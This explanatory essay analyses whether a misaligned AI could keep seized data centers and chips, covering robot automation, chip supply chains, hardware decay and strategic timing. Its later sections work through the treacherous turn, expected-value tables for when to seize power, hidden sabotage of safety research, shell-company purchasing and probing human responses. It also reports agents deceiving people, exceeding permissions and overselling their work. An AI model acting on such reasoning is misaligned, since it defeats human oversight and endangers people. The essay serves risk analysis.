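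Data centers are easier for robots than most workplaces, because the floors are flat and the equipment is standardized. Robots have moved tapes around backup libraries for decades. In Microsoft's experiments, a pair of robot arms completed a more delicate job. One arm moved cables out of the way and the other plugged in a transceiver, the small module that connects a fiber cable to a network switch. But data center technicians also have to trace leaks, replace pumps and deal with parts that don't fit.

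A high success rate on each step can still mean frequent failures on a long job. If a repair took 20 steps and a robot got each one right 97% of the time, it would finish the repair without a mistake only 54% of the time. Today, a person can correct the mistakes. An AI without human workers would need robots that could detect their own errors and recover from them.

### How fast robots could multiply

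Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly. Manufacturers delivered about 2,000 worldwide in 2024, according to All About Industries. In the first nine months of 2026 they shipped more than 38,000, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The counts are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted 22,000 worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, as ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports.

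Few of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 do industrial work. More than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, according to Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, about 4,000 robots combined.

Even robots that companies buy for work may not be doing much of it. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that only a few thousand of the about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility Robotics, which listed on the US stock market in November 2026, sold no robots in the first half of the year and had revenue of $174,362. Tesla had expected thousands of its Optimus robots to be working in its factories by the end of 2025. By its results call in July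 2026, it hadn't disclosed any verified units from its new production line, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Elon Musk blamed this on the lack of an existing supply chain for the parts.

Lee expects this sort of delay. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but most streets still have no delivery robots. Lee thinks humanoids would take longer to spread because they are more complex than a delivery robot, which is a box on wheels. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid with all the abilities of a person to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones.

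How much this matters depends on how fast production grows. If manufacturers made 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled production every year, they would have made about 13 million by the end of 2033 and 100 million by the end of 2036, close to Cotra's ten-year date. The research firm Omdia forecasts sales of 2.6 million in 2035, which requires growth of about 55% a year from the same starting point. At that rate, manufacturers would have made about 7 million by the end of 2035, and many of the early ones would have worn out.

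The faster path is possible, since production of humanoid robots has more than doubled each year so far. But it started from almost nothing, and most buyers were not using the robots to replace workers. Lee accepts that costs fall fairly predictably once a useful product is in mass production, but he doubts that today's humanoids are such a product.

### From the mine to the server room

To replace its hardware without people, an AI would need machines to do the work at every stage of making and running chips. The table shows roughly how automated each stage is in 2026, though the best sites are well ahead of the average.

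| Stage | What machines do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | Driverless trucks and drills work at some large mines | Blasting, repairs and most work at smaller mines |
| Silicon wafers | Computer-controlled furnaces grow crystals, and saws slice them | Preparing furnaces, replacing worn parts, solving quality problems |
| Lithography machines | The finished machines print patterns on wafers automatically | Building, installing and servicing the machines |
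| Chip factories | Robots carry wafers, and software schedules the work | Maintaining tools, tracing defects, managing supplies |
| Power equipment | Machines cut steel and make standard parts | Assembling and testing large transformers, and repairs on site |
| Data center repair | Software detects faults and moves work to other chips | Replacing parts, fixing leaks, rewiring |

Some stages depend on very few places. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made of exceptionally pure quartz, most of which comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene flooded the area in 2024 and closed the mines for about two weeks. People repaired the roads, railway and power lines. An AI would need robots that could do the same, there or at another deposit. Lee similarly argues that if even 1% of the work at a mine in Chile needs a person, somebody has to be in Chile to do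 it.

Lithography is probably the hardest stage of chipmaking to automate. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Installing one of the newest models takes about 250 engineers roughly six months.

An AI might not need the newest machines. It could keep existing ones running, or use simpler equipment to make older types of chips, which would do less work for the same electricity. Either option would leave it with less to master, but older chip factories also rely on pure chemicals, spare parts and people who know the equipment. In some ways they rely on people more, because they were built before so much of the handling was automated.

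### Why an almost empty chip factory needs people

In a modern chip factory, vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers from one machine to the next. A wafer may go through more than 1,000 steps over about three months with hardly anyone touching it, so the factory can appear to run itself.

Most of the people work elsewhere, watching for problems. A machine's performance changes as it runs. For example, residue builds up inside a chamber and changes how fast it removes material from a wafer. Engineers study the measurements and adjust the settings, and technicians open the machines to replace worn parts. Tiny errors matter because chips go through so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruins one chip in 10,000, about 90% of the chips survive, but if each step ruins one in 1,000, only about 37% do.

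A chip factory also can't run on stored supplies for long. The light-sensitive coating used in lithography generally expires within months, and the factory needs a steady supply of gases, very pure water and replacement parts. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off electricity to Samsung's chip factory in Austin, Texas. Samsung needed more than a month to restore normal production, even though its engineers and suppliers were all available.

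The number of workers is therefore a poor guide to how much a factory depends on them. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that machines do most of the physical work on a modern farm, but removing every person would still stop all output. She uses "adequacy" to mean the first point at which machines could produce anything at all without people. A chip factory that cut its staff by 95% would still fall short of adequacy if the remaining 5% did something that no machine could do.

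Lee thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of specialists know details such as which setting prevents a certain fault on a certain machine. Tide News gives an example of such knowledge in chemical plants, where experienced workers can tell what a machine's vibration or noise means.

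The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's factories in Arizona are a partial test of how long it takes to replace missing manufacturing knowledge. In 2023, TSMC delayed production there by about a year, to 2025, because it couldn't find enough skilled workers, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. By late 2024, the share of usable chips in early production was reportedly as high as at similar factories in Taiwan. TSMC solved the problem in a few years rather than decades because people who had the knowledge were still there to pass it on.

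Cotra gives two reasons why AI might acquire such knowledge. Chip factories are a bottleneck for the AI industry, so companies have a strong incentive to train AI on the work that limits production. AI may also become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and experiments. Her first reason seems strong for knowledge that can be recorded as data. For example, an AI could learn from sensor recordings which vibrations come before a breakdown. The reason is weaker for repairs that technicians do by feel, and for small suppliers whose work is too specialized for anyone to profit much from automating it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those jobs, so her argument about knowledge partly depends on her argument about robots.

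### Getting people to help

An AI that relies on people has a reason not to kill them. The research group AI Impacts argues in an essay that if a powerful AI killed everyone on Earth in the same second, as Yudkowsky has suggested could happen, it would also doom itself. Power plants would stop without their operators, chips last about five to seven years, and the people who knew how to make more would be dead.

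The AI might believe it could learn human workers' jobs afterwards, but its future would then depend on skills it had never used. It could practice first, but the essay argues that people would notice this much more easily than hidden intentions, since a chip factory, for example, is hard to run in secret.

The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and wants to survive to pursue them. AI Impacts accepts that the AI might not, in which case nothing would stop it from destroying itself along with its victims. One reader objected that the essay overstated the difficulties by never seriously considering how an AI would try to solve them.

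The most obvious solution is for an AI to keep people alive and pay, persuade or threaten them to do the work. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world while still depending on humans for important physical tasks. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, and he thinks the AI would need tens of millions of people. AI Impacts likewise thinks winning over everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder than persuading a small group.

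But most of these people wouldn't have to be loyal to the AI, or even know about it. A quartz miner doesn't ask which data center will use the chips made from it. An AI that can buy things through a shell company can draw on the whole world economy. In a partial seizure, people could end this by refusing to sell to the AI, but they would first have to work out which customer it was.

A few helpers who knew they were working for the AI would be enough for daily maintenance. Suppose the captured data center has the equivalent of 116,000 H100 chips and the AI pays 50 technicians $150,000 a year each, or $7.5 million in total. If 10% of the chips failed each year, replacing them at an assumed $30,000 each would cost about $350 million. In the rented compute case, the agent kept $30 million in bitcoin, which would pay the technicians for four years but buy only about 1,000 chips. New chips are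 also much easier to withhold than labor, since a handful of companies make them and 50 people can be found almost anywhere.

RAND's work on human extinction also treats independence from people as a requirement. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes how his team looked for ways an AI could kill everyone. They judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but that engineered diseases or a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases might not. An AI would need four things to succeed:

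- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to support it

The last is necessary because the AI would still have to reach isolated survivors after society had begun to collapse. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on such dangers, replied that an AI which had already taken control would have a very long time to build up whatever it lacked.

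That reply applies to an AI that people can no longer stop. In a partial seizure, people still run the mines, factories and ports, so they can interrupt the AI while it is building. But an AI doesn't need all four abilities to do terrible harm or hold a data center for several years.

### How quickly seized chips would wear out

Suppose 10% of an AI's working chips fail each year and nobody replaces them. After five years, 59% (0.9⁵) would remain, and after ten years, 35% (0.9¹⁰).

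The 10% rate is plausible. In 2024, Meta reported about 220 faults in chips or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. That works out at 9% a year, though restarting clears some faults, so the rate of permanent failures would be lower. AI Impacts gives a lifetime of five to seven years, which would mean a faster decline, but companies often retire working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run.

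The result also depends on whether one dead chip disables its whole server, which commonly holds eight AI chips. If it does, the decline is far steeper than if software can work around the dead chip and keep using the other seven. The table shows both cases for the captured data center's 116,000 chips, assuming a model with five trillion weights that needs 63 chips per copy.

| | At the start | After five years | After ten years |
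|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips, if software works around failures | 116,000 | 68,000 | 40,000 |
| Copies they can run | 1,800 | 1,100 | 640 |
| Working chips, if one failure disables a server | 116,000 | 1,700 | 25 |
| Copies they can run | 1,800 | 27 | None |

An AI could usually work around failures, so the first two rows are the safer guide. However, the chips might well outlast the rest of the building. An on-site power plant may run for only days or weeks without its operators, and one broken pump can stop a whole hall. The ten-year figures apply only if robots or helpers keep the electricity and cooling running.

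Better software could also offset the decline. An AI that needed 10% less computing each year to do the same work would maintain its output as its chips failed, and AI developers have often improved efficiency faster than that. Cotra expects a self-sufficient AI to begin by becoming efficient enough to run more copies on its existing hardware, though she thinks it would eventually run out of such improvements.

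People could still gain an advantage over time, because they would keep making new chips. If the rest of the world's computing power doubled every ten months, it would grow 64-fold in five years. An AI left with 59% of its chips by then would have less than a hundredth of its original share. People could use that advantage to search for copies of the AI and repair security flaws, as long as it couldn't get any of the new chips.

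Waiting works only if the AI can't do much damage in the meantime. An AI that still has 59% of its chips after five years could have used that time to hire helpers, steal money and send out copies of itself. If Cotra is right about the dates, it might also be able to take over robots and automated factories that didn't exist when it seized its first chips. If Lee is right, people could wait decades without losing control of the supply of new hardware.

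People could tolerate the delay if the AI were on satellites with their ground links cut, or in a foreign bunker with no network connection. In the power grid case, people need the grid back within hours, so how long the AI's chips last doesn't matter. In the scattered copies case, the hardware wouldn't decline, because the owners of the 20,000 hacked machines would keep repairing and replacing them without knowing they were maintaining an AI.

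## Whether an AI would act before it could keep what it takes

An AI that needs human technicians today might be able to use robots in ten years, and one with no copies abroad might have some next month. An AI that plans ahead can therefore wait to seize something until it would be harder for people to take back. The seizures that people reverse may then come mostly from careless or badly informed AIs, and people would learn little from them about an AI that waited.

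This strategic-waiting argument has three premises:

1. A capable AI can predict whether people would stop it.
2. Failing costs it more than waiting.
3. It therefore moves only when people are unlikely to reverse what it does.

The third premise follows from the others only if the AI has long-term goals and acts on them consistently.

### The treacherous turn

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines a period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at innocent people. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general AI and release it after it behaves well in a sealed test environment. But the AI cooperates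 only while it is weak, and once it is strong enough to win, it turns on them without warning. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

The safety record in this story is accurate, but people are wrong to assume that the trend will continue once the AI is strong enough to do better by not cooperating.

Bostrom adds that an AI might not try to survive. If it expected its developers to replace it with a system that had similar goals, it might malfunction in a reassuring way so that they trusted the replacement more. By the same logic, an AI might let people take back a small amount of the resources it had seized to make them overconfident.

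A treacherous turn doesn't require a secret plan. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It is helpful and earns money until it becomes clever enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Before that point, there is no hidden plot for investigators to find.

### Why warning shots may become rarer

Carlsmith calls it a "warning shot" when people see and correct unintended power-seeking in a fairly weak AI system. He expects more warning shots from weak systems because these systems are easier to stop and worse at predicting when people will stop them. Researchers may also provoke such behavior on purpose in environments they are confident they can control. Early warning shots are the most useful because they leave more time to work on the problem.

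He expects fewer warning shots as systems improve, whether or not developers have made them safer. A more capable AI can better predict which attempts people would catch, so it makes fewer of them. People might conclude that they had solved the problem, or that the earlier systems had misbehaved only because they weren't very intelligent.

The period of obvious misbehavior could also be very short. To seek power deliberately, an AI must understand what power would do for it. Carlsmith suggests that this is closely related to understanding what would happen if people caught it, so an AI might learn both at about the same time. That could happen even if AI abilities in general were improving slowly.

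Ben Garfinkel, a researcher Carlsmith quotes, is more optimistic. He argues that if progress is gradual, people should notice signs of a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably wouldn't keep building systems that fail in the same way. Carlsmith replies that people can recognize a problem without being able to solve it. For example, training an AI not to lie might teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. Some developers may also accept the risk for profit or a competitive advantage. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists agreed on it in the 1980s.

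Garfinkel's argument is convincing for failures that an AI can't hide or doesn't think to hide. The argument is weaker for an AI that recognizes which failures would alarm people, because gradual progress could make the AI better at hiding them.

### What waiting is worth

In a later essay, Carlsmith gives a way to test the second premise by comparing an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. The AI's choice depends on its chance of success, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the steps involved, how bad failure would be and how content it is with the alternative. He gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company with a 50% chance of success. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, whether she minds lying and how much she fears getting caught.

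Whether an AI should act now depends on its chances if it waits. Suppose it cares only about whether it ends up keeping a data center, and a failed attempt would end its later chances. Suppose also that if it waits, it has an 80% chance of still being in use when a better opportunity comes, and a 75% chance of succeeding then. Waiting gives it a 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% chance of keeping the data center, so it should act today only if its chance of success is above 60%.

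| What the AI expects | Value of waiting | Acts today if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of still being in use later | 60 | 60% |
| A 10% chance of still being in use later | 7.5 | 7.5% |
| The same 10%, but a replacement has an even chance of sharing its goals | 41 | 41% |
| Nothing after the current task matters | 0 | 0% |

Suppose an AI judges its chances correctly. If it has a secure future, people will reverse fewer than 40% of the seizures it attempts. If it expects its developer to retire it next month, they might reverse more than 90%. The argument that an AI would wait until it could keep what it takes is therefore strong in the first case and weak in the second.

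Developers could also use training to influence whether an AI acts before it can keep what it takes. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AIs prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. People could then pay a misaligned AI not to rebel, because it would choose a modest payment over a small chance of taking much more. Such an AI might also seize something only if it was very likely to keep it. Seizures would then be rarer, but people would reverse a smaller share of them.

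### Misjudging the odds

Even an AI that wants to wait for the right moment may misjudge it. Goldstein notes that wars are more likely when one side greatly overestimates its chances, as the United States did in the Bay of Pigs invasion. He thinks such mistakes are especially likely between AI and people because they have never fought each other and test scores don't translate into odds of victory. Each side may also analyze the same information differently, and each has a reason to bluff.

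To predict whether people would reverse a seizure, an AI would need to know things that may not be in any file it can read. In the captured data center case, these include whether the night manager has standing orders and whether the electricians keep a wiring diagram on paper. The AI may also be unable to tell a real opportunity from one that researchers have staged.

The AIs that act will tend to be those that overrate their chances, so people should win more often than those AIs expect. An early mistake is also more likely when there are many AIs. If 100 AIs each had an independent 1% chance of badly misjudging an opportunity and acting too soon, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. But copies of one model have the same training and would probably make the same mistakes, so 100 copies might all wait or all act together.

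A more capable AI would presumably make fewer of these errors. It could also cause small problems that look like ordinary software faults to learn how people respond. The first premise therefore seems doubtful for present systems but more plausible for much stronger ones.

### Replacement by newer models

AI companies replace their models often, which seems to give a misaligned AI a reason to hurry. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI should expect more capable models to make it obsolete.

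An AI facing replacement may still do better with hidden sabotage than with a seizure that people would notice. Redwood Research tells a story set in 2028 about a model that finds several security flaws in its data center, none of which offers a good enough chance of success to justify the risk of getting caught. The model quietly sabotages safety research instead, so people get no warning shot before its successor attempts a takeover.

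The older model gains from its efforts only if its successor shares its goals or rewards it for helping. Redwood Research doubts the older model could count on either. The two models might have quite different goals, particularly if each cares mainly about itself. The older model could try to shape its successor's training, but it would have to work in secret, and its own developers had already failed at the same task while working openly.

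Redwood Research therefore suggests offering these AIs a deal. An AI that revealed it was misaligned and reported security flaws would get a donation to a foundation that represented its interests. People would learn about the danger without first having to reverse a seizure. The main obstacle is that the AI would have to believe people would keep their promise.

### Competition with other AIs

Rivals can also give an AI more reason to act early. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* describes how one AI's open bid for power could prompt others to act. They might join in to get a share if it succeeded. They might also act for fear that people would catch it and then tighten controls on every AI, leaving those that had waited worse off.

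Goldstein notes that an AI also has a reason to strike first if it expects people to attack before it grows stronger.

Seizures aren't necessarily easier to reverse when AIs act early, because several could happen together. If a second AI escapes six months after the first, people may already have regained full control, but if it escapes a few days later, they have to deal with both at once. People who had practiced only on single incidents might not have enough investigators or repair crews.

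### AIs with no long-term plan

The argument that an AI would wait until it could keep what it takes doesn't apply to an AI whose only goal is to finish its current task. If it needs extra chips to finish a job tonight, it loses nothing when people take them back tomorrow, so it might seize them even if it were certain to lose them later.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* examines an AI that wants only the highest reward, the score developers use in training, on its current task. That task is its only chance to get what it wants, so it may not care whether people catch it afterwards. Developers could test for this by honestly offering an AI control of its own training inside a sealed environment, to see whether it gives itself the maximum score. The test would work only if the AI believed the offer.

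Such an AI would probably reveal itself early, but developers could make the problem harder to see by training against the behavior they notice. That training may produce an AI that is more patient or no longer believes the test is real. Redwood Research thinks developers could avoid this if they weren't in a race. In a race, they have to choose between using a model they know is misaligned, training away the warning signs, and falling behind.

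An AI with modest aims could also become dangerous later. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that once such an AI is capable enough, taking over may become the most reliable way to get what it wants, even if developers noticed the problem early on.

### What present systems do

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its first Frontier Risk Report, which found that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorized deployment but couldn't keep it running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or make it look finished. However, it knew of no extreme attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

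The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems fit this pattern because they were trying to complete assigned tests. Much of the misbehavior is also ordinary. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they haven't.

These cases suggest that present systems often act too early to keep what they take. They are weaker evidence about whether any AI is waiting for a better opportunity, because one that was doing so successfully would look much like an obedient one. However, METR found that the most advanced models still work through hard problems in written language, which people can monitor. A model planning a seizure over several months would therefore probably leave some trace in its reasoning. That safeguard would weaken if future models reasoned in a form people couldn't read.

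Experiments can't fully settle how a stronger system would behave. *Giving AIs safe motivations* explains that developers can't safely and directly test whether an AI would refuse a real chance to take control, because they would have to give it that chance. They can stage a fake one, but an AI may behave well only because it recognizes the test. A weaker model's behavior is also limited evidence, since it never had a realistic chance of keeping control.

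### How much a record of reversals proves

Suppose people have reversed 20 seizures in a row. If the next one comes from a similar AI in similar circumstances, their chance of reversing it is 21 in 22, or about 95%, by a standard rule of thumb. But if it comes from a patient AI that acts only when its chance of keeping what it takes is above 60%, and that judges this chance correctly, people have less than a 40% chance, however many earlier seizures they reversed. If both kinds of AI are equally likely, people's overall chance is below 68%.

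Past success in taking back resources should raise confidence that people could reverse a larger seizure if the AI behind it is no better than earlier ones at predicting how people will respond, or has some reason not to wait until it could keep what it takes. It should raise confidence much less if the AI is more capable and expects to remain in use. The worst case is that developers have trained newer models against every failure they caught, since the remaining failures would be the ones they are worst at catching.

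Some lessons apply in either case. If a drill shows that electricians can shut off a data center's batteries, the same switches will work against a more capable AI, provided people notice the seizure and reach them in time. Past success at finding hidden copies is less reassuring, because a more capable AI could hide its copies better.

Better defenses also lower an AI's chance of success today, so a patient AI would wait longer. If the defenses improve as quickly as the AI does, it may never act. That would be a success, but years without a seizure wouldn't show whether the AI was harmless, deterred or still waiting. If the defenses then fell behind, the first seizure might be one that people couldn't reverse.
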